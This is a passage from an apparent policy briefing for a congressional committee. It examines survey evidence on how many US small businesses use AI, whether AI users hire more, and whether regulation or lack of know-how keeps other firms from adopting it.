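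A trial in Kenya comes closest to the question before the committee because it tested advice from AI. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports that some of 640 entrepreneurs received an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the rest received a standard business guide. The mentor ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Over several months, it made no difference to revenue and profit on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been doing badly fell behind by roughly 8% to 10%.

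That is the pattern Cisneros warned of, and it supports Hoang's view that access alone isn't enough. A chatbot can give a struggling shop several plausible ideas, but the owner still has to know which one suits the shop's location, the season and its finances. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 and may give fewer bad suggestions. But the trial didn't include human coaching, so it can't show that coaching would have helped the weaker businesses.

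AI can also narrow gaps. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%, and by about a third among the newest and least skilled. Those agents answered similar questions all day, with an assistant that had learned from the company's best agents. A shop owner deciding whether to raise prices has no comparable help. Training may therefore do the most good when it covers specific tasks, such as answering customer emails or chasing unpaid invoices, and leaves larger decisions to an adviser who can look at the books. Detroit's consultants can do that for a few hundred businesses. An online course can't, though it can reach millions of owners for much less money.

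## How many small businesses use AI

Williams said nearly three quarters of small businesses use AI, while Crenshaw said 58%. ASBN's report on the hearing added a federal figure of 8.8%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys behind them used different questions and covered different businesses.

### Tracing the figures

Crenshaw's figure came from his employer, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which announced in August 2025 that 58% of small businesses used generative AI, up from 40% in 2024. Teneo Research ran the survey with the U.S. Chamber, according to the Columbia Montour Chamber, a local business group. IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025) gives the sample as 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees, surveyed between 6 and 26 June 2025. The survey data were therefore 13 months old when Crenshaw cited the figure to the committee.

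The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's next edition of *Empowering Small Business* (2026), published on 2 October, put the share of small businesses using AI at 66%. The Chamber calls this a rise of eight points, but it described the earlier figure as use of generative AI and the new one as use of AI. The wider term can include many more businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had reported that 98% of small businesses used some tool enabled by AI, while 40% used generative AI. If the Chamber changed its survey question as well as its label, that may account for some of the rise.

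Williams's figure is harder to trace, since neither ASBN nor Legis1 names a source for it. Several surveys from the first half of 2026 come close:

- WICPA's *Most small business owners are ‘happy’ with AI advances, survey finds* (2026) reports that 74% of 610 owners were using AI tools.
- Goldman Sachs found 76% among 1,256 owners.
- Connected Commerce Council's *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026), from the group also known as 3C, gives 70% of more than 4,000 business leaders, but that includes those who only planned to invest in AI.

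The 74% fits "nearly three-quarters" best, though the match proves nothing.

Williams also said the share had more than tripled in three years, and Legis1 gives the starting point as about one in five. That is close to the Chamber's figure of 23% for 2023. A current rate of 74% would be more than triple 23%, but the Chamber's own later figures are only 2.5 and 2.9 times the 2023 rate. Williams or his staff may have compared the Chamber's 2023 figure with a newer one from another survey, in which case part of the apparent growth would come from switching surveys.

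The 8.8% figure comes from *AI in Business*, a short study that the SBA's Office of Advocacy published in September 2025 using Census Bureau data. The office's announcement, *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025), defines a small business as one with fewer than 250 employees, the same limit the Chamber uses. ASBN gives the corresponding rate for large businesses as 10.5%. The Census and Chamber surveys were taken within a few months of each other, but they produced rates of 8.8% and 58% for firms below the same size limit.

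### What counts as using AI

A survey from May 2025 shows how much can depend on one definition. Reimagine Main Street, a project that brings together business owners, investors and policymakers, questioned nearly 1,000 businesses with annual revenue between $25,000 and $5 million. PayPal supported the work. Reimagine Main Street's *AI Adoption Trends and Strategic Insights* (2025) sorts the businesses as follows:

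- 239 were using AI in daily operations, marketing or planning.
- 487 were exploring their options, or had experimented with AI without using it regularly.
- 221 had no current plans to use it.

That makes 947 businesses. Regular users account for 239 of them, or 25%. Including the explorers raises the count to 726, or just under 77%, which Reimagine Main Street reports as 76% because it adds two rounded percentages. A speaker could use the same answers to claim that three quarters of small firms have taken up AI or that three quarters don't use it regularly.

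Somewhere between 25% and 77% of owners had ever tried AI. The exact share is unclear because the 487 explorers include both people who had experimented with a chatbot and people who had only looked into AI.

Other headline rates also include owners who are only experimenting with AI, which inflates them. In February 2026 the Small Business Expo reported that 71.4% of 693 owners surveyed used AI tools. This included 36.2% who used AI regularly and 35.2% who were experimenting.

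The Federal Reserve's Small Business Credit Survey, which mainly covers firms' finances and access to credit, received responses from 13,608 businesses with fewer than 500 employees between September and November 2024. Unlike the Census survey, it includes businesses with no paid staff. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that nearly 40% were using AI or planning to use it. The share already using AI would have to be lower. The Chamber's 40% for the same year includes only users of generative AI.

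### The Census Bureau changed its question

The best evidence on businesses with a payroll comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses from a group of 1.2 million, so each business gets it once every twelve weeks, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) by Simon Willison, a software developer who charts the results. The results represent all employers outside farming, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). They leave out one-person businesses, which make up most of the total.

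In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. According to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025. The Office of Advocacy's 8.8% figure comes from the same question.

The phrase about goods and services confused some respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some "did not see their business as a producer of goods or services". Others answered no, then told interviewers who followed up that they used AI for other work. A plumber who used a chatbot to write reminders about unpaid invoices could reasonably have answered no, because the reminders aren't part of the service the plumber sells. Ramp sells businesses software for managing their spending, but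 the reasons it quotes come from the bureau.

The U.S. Census Bureau broadened the question on 17 November 2025, according to Poleg, who publishes a chart of the series. On its current questionnaire, the bureau asks "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?", so the plumber counts as a user. Respondents can answer yes, no or do not know.

The first survey with the broader question, which covered 3 to 16 November 2025, gave a rate of 17.3% for all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the rise from about 10% must come from the new wording, since few businesses can have taken up AI within a few weeks. Comparing the 8.8% from September 2025 with a Census rate from 2026 therefore greatly overstates the growth.

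The rate has still risen quickly since the question changed. It reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up more than seven points in under eleven months. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put it at a quarter of US businesses in early December.

Willison's chart gives these rates by firm size, using data released on 22 October 2026 and averaging the latest six surveys:

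| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |

Firms with fewer than 20 employees are the large majority of employers, so their average rate of AI use can't be far from the national rate of 24.6%. In February 2025, under the old survey question, firms with one to four employees had the second-highest rate of any size group, at 7%, according to ITIF (2025). One possible reason is that the owner of a very small firm can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission and will know about it when answering the survey.

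The rate of AI use is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees, because bigger employers use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes extra questions on AI that the Census Bureau added to the survey in the winter of 2025–26. According to an AI-assisted summary of the paper, The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% with this weighting.

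### Why private surveys still find more users

Even with the broader question, the Census rate is well under half of the Chamber's 66%. A sample with too many larger firms could explain some of the difference, but the gap remains among firms of similar size. In May 2026 the U.S. Chamber Foundation, the Chamber's charitable arm, found that 59% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees used AI for work tasks. The Census rate for that size group was 32% in the spring, according to Big Ideas for Small Business. The foundation found a rate of 43% among firms with two to nine employees, while the Census rate for firms with four or fewer was below 20%.

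The Census Bureau's short time window probably explains part of this. A shop owner who used ChatGPT to write her Christmas promotions and hasn't opened it since would answer no in late January, but she might well say yes to a pollster who asked in general terms whether she uses AI. The bureau's examples of AI may also play a part. They include "machine learning" and "natural language processing" but no chatbot by name, so an owner who uses ChatGPT every day might not realize that it counts.

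The people who respond may differ too. The Census questionnaire asks about inventories, demand and prices before AI, so an owner's interest in technology probably has little effect on whether they respond. A survey about AI is more likely to attract people who use it. Several sponsors of such surveys, including Intuit, also sell software or services to small businesses. Intuit's *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) found that roughly seven in ten businesses across four countries use AI regularly. According to the Star-Telegram, the report puts regular use in the United States at more than three quarters by January 2026, up from under half in mid-2024. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) describes a survey by Thryv, a marketing platform, which found that 66% use AI, up from 55% a year earlier. Thryv sensibly excluded its own customers from the sample.

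| Survey | Respondents | Period | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Employers of all sizes, except farms | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Reimagine Main Street, with PayPal | 947 businesses, revenue $25,000 to $5 million | May 2025 | Regular use | 25% |
| Federal Reserve | 13,608 firms under 500 employees, with or without staff | Sept.–Nov. 2024 | Using or planning to use | Nearly 40% |
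| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 3,870 firms under 250 employees | June 2025 | Generative AI | 58% |
| Thryv | 561 owners and decision-makers | Published July 2026 | AI adoption | 66% |
| Small Business Expo | 693 owners | Feb. 2026 | Regular use or experimenting | 71.4% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1,256 owners in its own program | Jan.–Feb. 2026 | Current use | 76% |
| Intuit | 34,364 owners in four countries | To Jan. 2026 | Regular use | Over 75% in the US |

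The private surveys agree too closely to be dismissed as advertising. Most of those from 2026 put the share of small businesses using AI between about two thirds and three quarters, which is probably a fair estimate of how many owners would say they use it. The Census figure is a better measure of how many employers have AI at work in an ordinary two-week period. It is also safer for Congress to use when tracking change, as long as figures from before November 2025 aren't compared with later ones.

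### Trying a tool and relying on it

Goldman's survey is the most useful one on how deeply firms use AI. Goldman Sachs 10,000 Small Businesses Voices published it, and Tristan Bove reported on it for Fortune in March 2026, in *Goldman Sachs says small businesses are embracing AI*. Babson College and the polling firm David Binder Research questioned the 1,256 owners between 27 January and 4 February. While 76% said they used AI, only 14% said it was fully embedded in their core operations. If the 14% is a share of all the owners, as Bove reads it, fewer than one in five AI users had fully embedded it.

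All the owners had taken part in Goldman's business education program, so they had already shown an interest in running their firms better and are probably more likely than most owners to use AI. The rate among all small businesses may well be lower than 14%. The group that published the survey also organizes program participants to lobby. When it announced the results, it reported that 85% of the owners supported the AI for Main Street Act, one of the House's training bills.

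A restaurant owner who asks a chatbot for a Valentine's Day menu description is using AI, but she would write the description herself if the tool failed. An owner who has connected AI to her bookings, sales records and suppliers' prices, and orders ingredients based on its forecasts, has built it into the business and relies on it. If it failed, she would need another way to decide how much fish to buy.

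Most small firms seem closer to the first owner. Bove reports that fewer than a quarter of the businesses in the Chamber's 2025 survey used AI for tasks such as managing supply chains, finding potential customers or getting new insights about products. Writing copy was among the common uses. Among Reimagine Main Street's 239 regular users, 91% relied on AI for marketing, and owners generally wanted to try it first on small tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

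Technology firms are further along. In its letter to the committee, ACT said that 45% of small US technology firms had fully integrated AI into their workflows. Since 62% of those firms used AI at all, nearly three quarters of the users had fully integrated it, compared with fewer than one in five in Goldman's survey. In both cases owners decided for themselves what full integration meant, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A roof repair company has fewer tasks for AI than a software company, which can use it to write code all day.

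Businesses that use AI may not use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Goldman, by contrast, reports that 93% of owners using AI said it had a positive impact. Both findings can be true, since an owner may be glad to save an hour on newsletters without seeing any change in the business's output. Not all the executives' firms were small, so the survey is only a rough guide to small businesses.

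Speakers could cite the 76% to argue that businesses are adopting AI well enough without government help, or the 14% to argue that most haven't gone beyond the easiest uses. The 14% is more relevant to a decision about training.

### Industries

Crenshaw told the committee that about 70% of smaller technology firms and 65% of smaller entertainment companies used generative AI. About half of retailers, restaurants and other businesses with physical premises used it, according to ASBN.

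Census data show the same pattern, with larger differences. Fortune's December article reported that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms used AI, more than twice the national rate. Health care was slightly above average, at 27.6% in the survey that found 24.6% for all businesses. Kent Applied's figures show that the health care rate had risen from 18.1% in November 2025, slightly faster than the overall rate.

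The gap between industries appears wider in the Census data than in the Chamber's, although the industry groups do not match exactly. In the Chamber's data, technology firms are about 1.4 times as likely as shops and restaurants to use AI. In the Census data, computing and publishing firms are about 2.4 times as likely as the average business to use it. One plausible reason is that many restaurants have tried generative AI but few use it every fortnight, whereas software companies use it every day.

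Reimagine Main Street found that regular AI users came mostly from professional and other knowledge-based services. Construction and food businesses were well represented among both the explorers and the firms with no plans to use AI. Younger owners were the most likely to be using AI already, while a third of owners aged 65 or over had no plans to start.

### Whether small firms are catching up with large ones

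ASBN cited the Office of Advocacy's figures to support Williams's claim that small businesses are catching up. Six months before the September 2025 study, the Census rates of AI use were 6.3% for small businesses and 11.1% for large ones. By September they were 8.8% and 10.5%, so the gap shrank from 4.8 percentage points to 1.7.

About a fifth of that improvement came from large firms reporting less use of AI. Willison recalls a chart from the investment firm Apollo, also from September 2025, titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The Office of Advocacy had compared the two groups during a temporary dip in large firms' reported use.

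The broader question produced very different results. In the autumn of 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 24.6% of all businesses, a gap of about 16 points. The second figure includes large firms, but there are too few of them to raise it much. Large firms were about 1.7 times as likely as businesses in general to use AI. They had been 1.2 times as likely as small firms in September 2025 and nearly twice as likely in early 2024.

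The change of wording prevents a direct comparison, and may itself have widened the gap. Large companies have separate departments for personnel, finance and marketing, so a question about "any business function" gives them more chances to answer yes. The narrow gap of 2025 is also doubtful, because the old question did not cover the office work that many employees of large companies do.

Only the surveys since November 2025 can show, using a consistent question, whether small firms are gaining on larger ones, and they weakly support Williams. Between the spring and October of 2026, the rate for firms with 100 to 249 employees rose from 32% to 33.5%, while the rate for all businesses rose from between 17% and 20% to 24.6%. But the 33.5% is an average over six surveys, which lags when use is rising, so the larger firms' rate probably rose more than these figures show. The comparison also leaves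 out the largest firms, which Williams had in mind.

The Office of Advocacy estimated in 2025 that small businesses were about a year behind large ones. A similar estimate for 2026 is about two years, which is how long the rate for all businesses would take to reach large firms' current 40.7% if it kept rising by roughly eight percentage points a year, as it did over the past year. Small firms are adopting AI quickly, as Williams said, but they remain well behind large ones. He also said they are catching up faster than in any earlier wave of innovation. Testing that claim would require comparable records of how small and large firms adopted computers and the internet, and he cited none in the remarks that ASBN quotes.

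Some gap would remain even if workers in small and large firms used AI equally. Suppose every worker has a 5% chance of using it in a two-week period. The chance that at least one worker uses it is about 19% in a firm of four (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 92% in a firm of 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The actual gap between firms of those sizes is much smaller, perhaps because small-firm owners use AI more than the average employee does, or because whoever fills in the form at a larger company doesn't know which colleagues use it.

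## Whether small businesses that use AI hire more

Williams told the hearing that 82% of small businesses using AI had increased their workforce over the past year. Legis1 interpreted the figure as a sign that AI was leading businesses to expand rather than cut jobs, and ACT repeated it in its letter to the committee. If AI were creating jobs at small businesses, the case against a law that slowed its adoption would be much stronger. The figure comes from a real survey, but the survey can't show that AI created the jobs.

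### The survey behind the 82%

The figure comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's June 2025 survey of 3,870 firms, which is also the source of Crenshaw's 58% adoption rate. About 2,245 of the firms used AI, and about 1,840 of those reported a bigger workforce. The Chamber labeled this result "Increased Workforce" and listed it beside similar results for sales (85%) and profits (84%). It published the wording of many of its questions but not this one, so an owner who had replaced a departing cashier or hired a student for the summer might have said yes.

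The Chamber gave no matching national figure for firms without AI. The closest substitute is a chart that sorts firms by how many technologies they use, from search engines to accounting software. Among firms using one technology or none, 77% had increased their sales. The percentages printed on the chart for sales, profits and employment are all between 77% and 82%, so most firms in the sample seem to have been growing, including those that used little technology.

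That raises doubts about who answered. The survey ran online, and 37% of the firms used a platform for cryptocurrency or stablecoins (digital money tied to the dollar), which seems very high for a cross-section of small businesses. The results also vary widely by state. The share of AI users that had added workers was 57% in Virginia and 100% in Alaska and West Virginia. If the 3,870 firms were spread evenly across the states, each would have about 77. Only 31% of the surveyed West Virginia firms used AI, so the 100% there may come from about two dozen businesses.

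### Other counts of hiring

If 58% of small businesses use AI and 82% of those added staff, then at least about 48% of all small businesses added staff (0.58 × 0.82). But in its own quarterly index of small-business conditions, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce found in the second quarter of 2025 that only 28% had increased staff over the past year. Even if all of those businesses used AI, only about half of AI users would have added staff (28 ÷ 58).

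The two surveys may have reached different mixes of firms. A company with 100 employees is more likely to add at least one person in a year than a company with three, so a sample with more large firms would show more growth. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Hiring had also slowed by the time Williams spoke. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the share of firms adding staff at 19% in the second quarter of 2026, and Sullivan gives 17% for the third. The "past year" in the 82% figure ended in June 2025, so Williams was describing a better year for hiring than the year before the hearing.

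Official employment data also make 48% look too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses unemployment insurance records to count the workplaces that gain and lose jobs, and in an ordinary quarter it finds about as many shrinking as growing. Those records cover only businesses with a payroll, which are about 6 million of the 36 million small businesses. But 48% of the total would be about 17 million, and few one-person businesses hire a first employee in any given year.

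### What the Chamber found in 2026

In the October 2026 edition, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that businesses using AI were at least seven percentage points more likely than others to report growth in their workforce, sales and profits. The Chamber's launch announcement, *The Chamber's Free Enterprise Opportunity Tour Rolls into Detroit* (2026), gives the hiring advantage as "10% more likely".

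If both numbers describe the same gap of about seven percentage points, roughly 70% of the businesses without AI had also added staff, since seven is 10% of 70. The Chamber had published its index finding of 17% for all small businesses two days earlier. If the announcement instead meant a gap of ten percentage points, the rate for businesses without AI can't be calculated.

Businesses that used any two or more technology platforms had an advantage of roughly ten points over low-tech businesses. The platforms the Chamber listed in 2025 included email with a spam filter and smartphone cameras, which are unlikely to create jobs by themselves. Firms that use more tools probably differ from other firms in ways that also help them grow, and the same may be true of firms that use AI.

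The Chamber has more heavily publicized another result, that 47% of small businesses said AI was creating jobs, while 6% said it was enabling them to reduce headcount. In the launch announcement, Neil Bradley, the Chamber's policy chief, cited a "four-to-one advantage", based on the 25% who said AI was creating permanent jobs. Four weeks later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Hosted Small Business AI Forum* (2026) used the 47% figure and put the advantage at "nearly eight-to-one". Temporary or contract work presumably accounts for the difference between the 25% and the 47%.

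Both ratios count firms, not jobs. If four firms each hire one person and a fifth lets four people go, the ratio is four to one but total employment hasn't changed. The answers also depend on owners' opinions about why they hired, which is hard to judge when sales, interest rates and staff turnover are also changing.

### Growing firms may be the ones that buy AI

Firms that use AI can be more likely to hire even if AI has no effect on hiring. Suppose that 40 of 100 firms are growing and hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. They have more orders to process and more customers to answer, so 30 of them buy AI. Of the 60 firms that aren't growing, 24 buy it. Then 30 of the 54 AI users (56%) are hiring, compared with 10 of the 46 other firms (22%), a gap of 34 points.

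Owner age probably explains some of the link between AI use and hiring. In the Chamber's 2025 index, 42% of Generation Z and millennial owners had added staff, compared with 11% of baby boomers and older owners. Older owners are also less likely to use AI, according to Federal Reserve survey results in the San Francisco Fed's *Small Business and AI* (2026). The age of the business may matter too. A third of businesses no more than ten years old had added staff, compared with 9% of those over 20. JPMorganChase, which tracked its business customers' payments for AI services from 2019 to 2025, found that newer firms were initially more likely to adopt AI. The Fed found no such pattern among businesses with employees.

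More than half of the AI users in the Chamber's 2025 survey had used it for a year or less, so some of the growth they reported came before they had AI. Firms that closed before the June survey could not answer it, whether or not they had used AI. Their absence exaggerates growth among both users and non-users, though not necessarily the difference between them.

### Following the same firms' payrolls

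The best study of small US firms so far is Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026), published two months after the hearing. Gusto sells payroll software, so it could look up headcounts in its own records instead of asking owners to remember them. It compared 1,593 businesses that used generative AI with 669 that knew about AI but hadn't adopted it.

Gusto's economists measured how much each adopter's headcount changed from the quarter before adoption over the next four quarters, and compared that with the change at businesses that hadn't adopted AI, or hadn't yet. Adopters grew faster, and the estimated gap in growth rose from about 4.5 to 6.8 percentage points by the end of the year. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before adoption, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already faster-growing firms.

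The increase came from businesses with fewer than ten employees, which grew about 10% more than similar businesses without AI, or about one extra person for a firm of nine. Businesses with 10 to 24 employees showed no change. Small businesses in health care, education and other community services grew most, by 19%, and many of their new employees were therapists or dental hygienists rather than technical staff.

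Gusto acknowledges that this is a correlation. An owner who plans to expand next year may start using AI now to prepare, and a comparison of past growth wouldn't reveal that plan. Owners reported only the year they first used AI, so the starting quarter is imprecise. Gusto also found the same hiring gains at businesses that used AI for everyday tasks as at businesses that built it deep into their operations. Gusto presents this as good news for beginners, but if AI were causing the hiring, heavier use would probably lead to more of it. The finding fits at least as well with the idea that energetic owners both try AI and hire people.

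A trial that gave AI to some firms at random would avoid this problem. The Kenyan trial of an AI mentor assigned it at random, but measured revenue and profit rather than hiring.

An earlier study, Gusto's *The Reality of AI’s Impact on Small Businesses*, followed about 7,700 businesses for nearly three years. It measured exposure, meaning how much of a firm's work AI could speed up, rather than whether the firm used AI. When exposure rose by ten percentage points, revenue was about 2.2% higher six months later, and the firm had 1.6% more employees, according to Accounting Today's *AI connected to slightly more hiring*. But a florist who hires a bookkeeper raises the firm's exposure even if the bookkeeper never uses AI, so the study is weaker evidence about AI use than the one from September.

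### Young workers in exposed jobs

In a paper published in August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they were describing a problem for one group of workers, not a general loss of jobs.

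Their finding concerns occupations, so it can't show whether small firms that use AI hire more or less. A young software developer counts as working in an exposed job whether the employer is a five-person studio or a large bank, and whether or not the employer has bought any AI. The 19% and the 82% could both be accurate if, for example, young developers lost ground mainly at big companies while dental practices that use AI added hygienists.

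Gusto's exposure study comes closest to answering the question for small firms, though it didn't separate firms that used AI from firms that didn't. Total employment at Gusto's customers grew by 9.6% between January 2023 and November 2025, but employment in highly exposed jobs, such as customer service and administration, grew by only 3.4%. In those jobs, employment fell among workers aged 22 to 28 and rose among older workers. Small businesses therefore seem to share at least part of the pattern, and some may be adding workers overall while no longer hiring beginners for office jobs.

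### Changed tasks

Accounts of the hearing contain little about jobs beyond the 82% figure. According to the Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project, Hoang gave examples of Detroit businesses that use AI to scale up, but a business can increase its sales without hiring. Rep. King-Hinds's office listed the "complex ways AI alters the labor needs of small businesses" among the hearing's themes. That phrase describes the evidence better than a single percentage does, because many owners report that AI has changed the work their employees do without eliminating jobs.

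An Ipsos survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in May and June 2026 found that 73% of small employers using AI said it had affected employees' roles and responsibilities. TechInformed reports that 65% said it had affected hiring and personnel decisions, which could mean hiring more people, fewer people or different people. In the Chamber's 2025 survey, 36% of AI users said they were recruiting people who already had AI skills.

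Hiring depends heavily on how businesses use the time that AI saves. Among employers who said AI had mostly improved speed or quality, 65% said employees used the gain to do more or better work, and 36% said it helped them avoid overtime. The Foundation recorded employers' opinions and did not measure hours. TechInformed contrasts the Foundation's results with an experiment among 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, where active users of an AI tool spent two fewer hours a week on email but showed no detectable change in their mix of tasks.

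The argument that AI helps small firms grow is that it frees the owner's time, which limits how many customers a very small firm can serve. If AI handles four hours of paperwork a week, the owner can spend that time finding customers, and may then need to hire someone to do the extra work. Gusto's results fit this argument well, since the gains were largest in the smallest firms and many of the new employees served customers directly. A dental practice, for example, can use AI to help with patient records but still needs a hygienist to clean teeth.

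### Hires and freelancers that AI may replace

The same saving can also make a new employee unnecessary. A company that would have hired an assistant to answer emails may find that its existing staff can manage with AI. A count of layoffs misses this effect because nobody loses a job. Gusto's *Main Street Meets Machine Learning* (Bowen, 2025) reports that just 5% of businesses were cutting headcount, but that figure doesn't show how many had decided not to hire.

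New firms may show the effect more clearly, since they have no existing staff to keep. In *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, Bowen (2026) compared firms founded in 2023 and 2024 in two industries well suited to AI, information and professional services. After a year, the 2024 firms had about 6% fewer employees than the 2023 firms had at the same age, and those in the San Francisco Bay Area had about 16% fewer. Bowen found no significant difference in other industries. He argues that borrowing became easier in 2024, which should have increased hiring. But he didn't know which firms used AI, and laid-off technology workers setting up small consultancies could have produced a similar pattern.

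Smaller firms don't necessarily mean fewer jobs in total, because more firms may open. If each new firm has 6% fewer employees, the number of new firms must rise by about 6.4% to keep employment the same. Applications to start businesses had climbed to around 500,000 a month by late 2025, though many applicants never hire anyone.

The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of small businesses is the strongest evidence that AI replaces labor in existing firms. Well over half of owners in every size group said AI had not changed their payroll spending, but among firms with fewer than ten employees, considerably more reported a cut than an increase. Where headcount had changed, the median change was a loss of one employee, or a quarter of the staff in a firm of four.

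The Fed's finding seems to contradict Gusto's, which showed the most growth in firms of the same size. The two may differ partly because the Fed asked owners what AI had done, while Gusto measured how many people they employed. An owner who uses AI instead of a part-time assistant will notice the saving. If she then hires two cooks because the restaurant is busy, she will probably attribute those hires to demand. A firm can therefore cut some labor with AI and still grow. Neither study establishes how many people the same firms would have employed without AI.

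Few firms seem to have made large job cuts so far. According to TechInformed, a Census Bureau working paper found that 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI. The Upwork Research Institute reported in Fortune (2025) that businesses with 10 to 499 employees had largely avoided that year's mass layoffs, though Upwork makes money by supplying such businesses with freelancers.

Heavier use may have different effects. In Britain, *AI adoption and workforce change in SMEs* (2026) reports that about a fifth of small and medium-sized firms with custom-built AI had reduced staff because of it. Only around one firm in ten had such a system, and most users relied on general tools such as ChatGPT. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that US executives, not all of them at small firms, had seen little effect on employment but expected AI to lower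 headcount by 1.2% over three years.

Freelancers may lose work to AI before employees do, because a business can stop ordering illustrations or advertising copy without dismissing anyone. In the Fed's survey, about a third of AI users said AI had changed how much they spent on outside services, and one-person businesses were more likely than businesses with employees to have cut that spending. Outside services include accountants and agencies as well as freelancers, so the survey doesn't measure how much freelance work has disappeared.

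Many of those freelancers are themselves small businesses with no employees. If a café owner saves $300 by having AI design a menu, the designer who would have done it loses $300 in sales. The owner may report that AI helped the café grow, but the designer's loss doesn't appear in any count of jobs because she was never on a payroll.

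## Whether rules or lack of know-how keep others from using AI

Crenshaw told the committee that about a third of the small businesses that don't use generative AI cite regulatory uncertainty. Another third aren't sure how the technology applies to their business, and roughly one in five can't find workers trained to use it, according to ASBN. The first reason supports passing the national law that the Chamber wants, while the other two support funding the training that Hoang wants.

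### What non-users say

The Chamber's own survey from June 2025 gives a different picture. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked businesses without AI why they weren't using it, as it had in the two previous years:

| Reason for not using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about the quality of the tools | 27% | 24% | 33% |
| Concern about cost | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| Concern about legal or compliance issues | 20% | 25% | 28% |
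| Don't know enough about it | 38% | 31% | 24% |
| Don't see how it would help | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Staff not trained or not suitable | 7% | 13% | 16% |

Legal worries ranked third in 2025, behind quality and cost, neither of which appears in ASBN's account of Crenshaw's testimony. The 28% is fairly close to the one-third he cited, but no answer about understanding AI reached one-third that year. He may have had newer figures, since the Chamber published another edition of the survey in October 2026.

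The percentages for 2025 add up to more than 150, so owners could choose more than one reason. An owner who doesn't know enough about AI may also have no trained staff, so adding up the last three rows would count some owners twice. Between 24% and 60% of non-users gave at least one of those three reasons. That range is too wide to show whether lack of know-how or fear of the law keeps more businesses from using AI.

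"Legal or compliance issues" also covers more than new AI laws. An accountant who won't paste clients' tax records into a chatbot might choose that answer because of confidentiality duties that are much older than AI. A national AI law would probably leave those duties in place.

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of small businesses not using generative AI fell from 77% to 42%. The share of these non-users with legal concerns rose from 20% to 28%, but because there were fewer non-users overall, those with legal concerns fell from about 15% to 12% of all small businesses. Non-users who said they didn't know enough about AI fell much further, from about 29% to 10% of all small businesses. Presumably, many owners who were merely unfamiliar with AI in 2023 have since tried it, and the remaining non-users have more specific objections.

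The Census Bureau asked employers a similar question in the winter of 2023–24. Their most common reason for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. Some were surely right, but others may not have known about uses such as writing a plumbing company's estimates. The responses don't show how many were in each group, but neither group was citing regulation.

### Worrying about rules and acting on the worry

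The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's best-known figure on regulation, which ACT repeated in its letter to the committee, is that 65% of small businesses worry about conflicting state laws. The Chamber had asked owners whether they worried that "having to comply with different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state would raise their compliance and litigation costs. The question covered privacy law as well as AI, and the respondents included businesses that already used AI.

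Following several sets of rules probably would cost more, so a statement like that is easy to agree with, and agreement doesn't show how much the cost matters compared with an owner's other problems. In the 2026 edition, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that inflation was the top challenge for small businesses, named by 32%.

Owners' use of AI grew along with their worries about regulation. Between 2024 and 2025, the share worried about conflicting state laws rose by 14 percentage points, and the share using generative AI rose by 18. In 2026, about six in ten were worried, and AI use had reached 66%. Among businesses already using AI in 2025, 69% feared that changing AI regulations could harm them.

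These surveys can't rule out that use might have grown even faster without the worry. A better test would compare the change in AI use in a state after its law took effect with the change in similar states that had no such law. Nobody can run that test on Colorado yet, because its law has never been in force.

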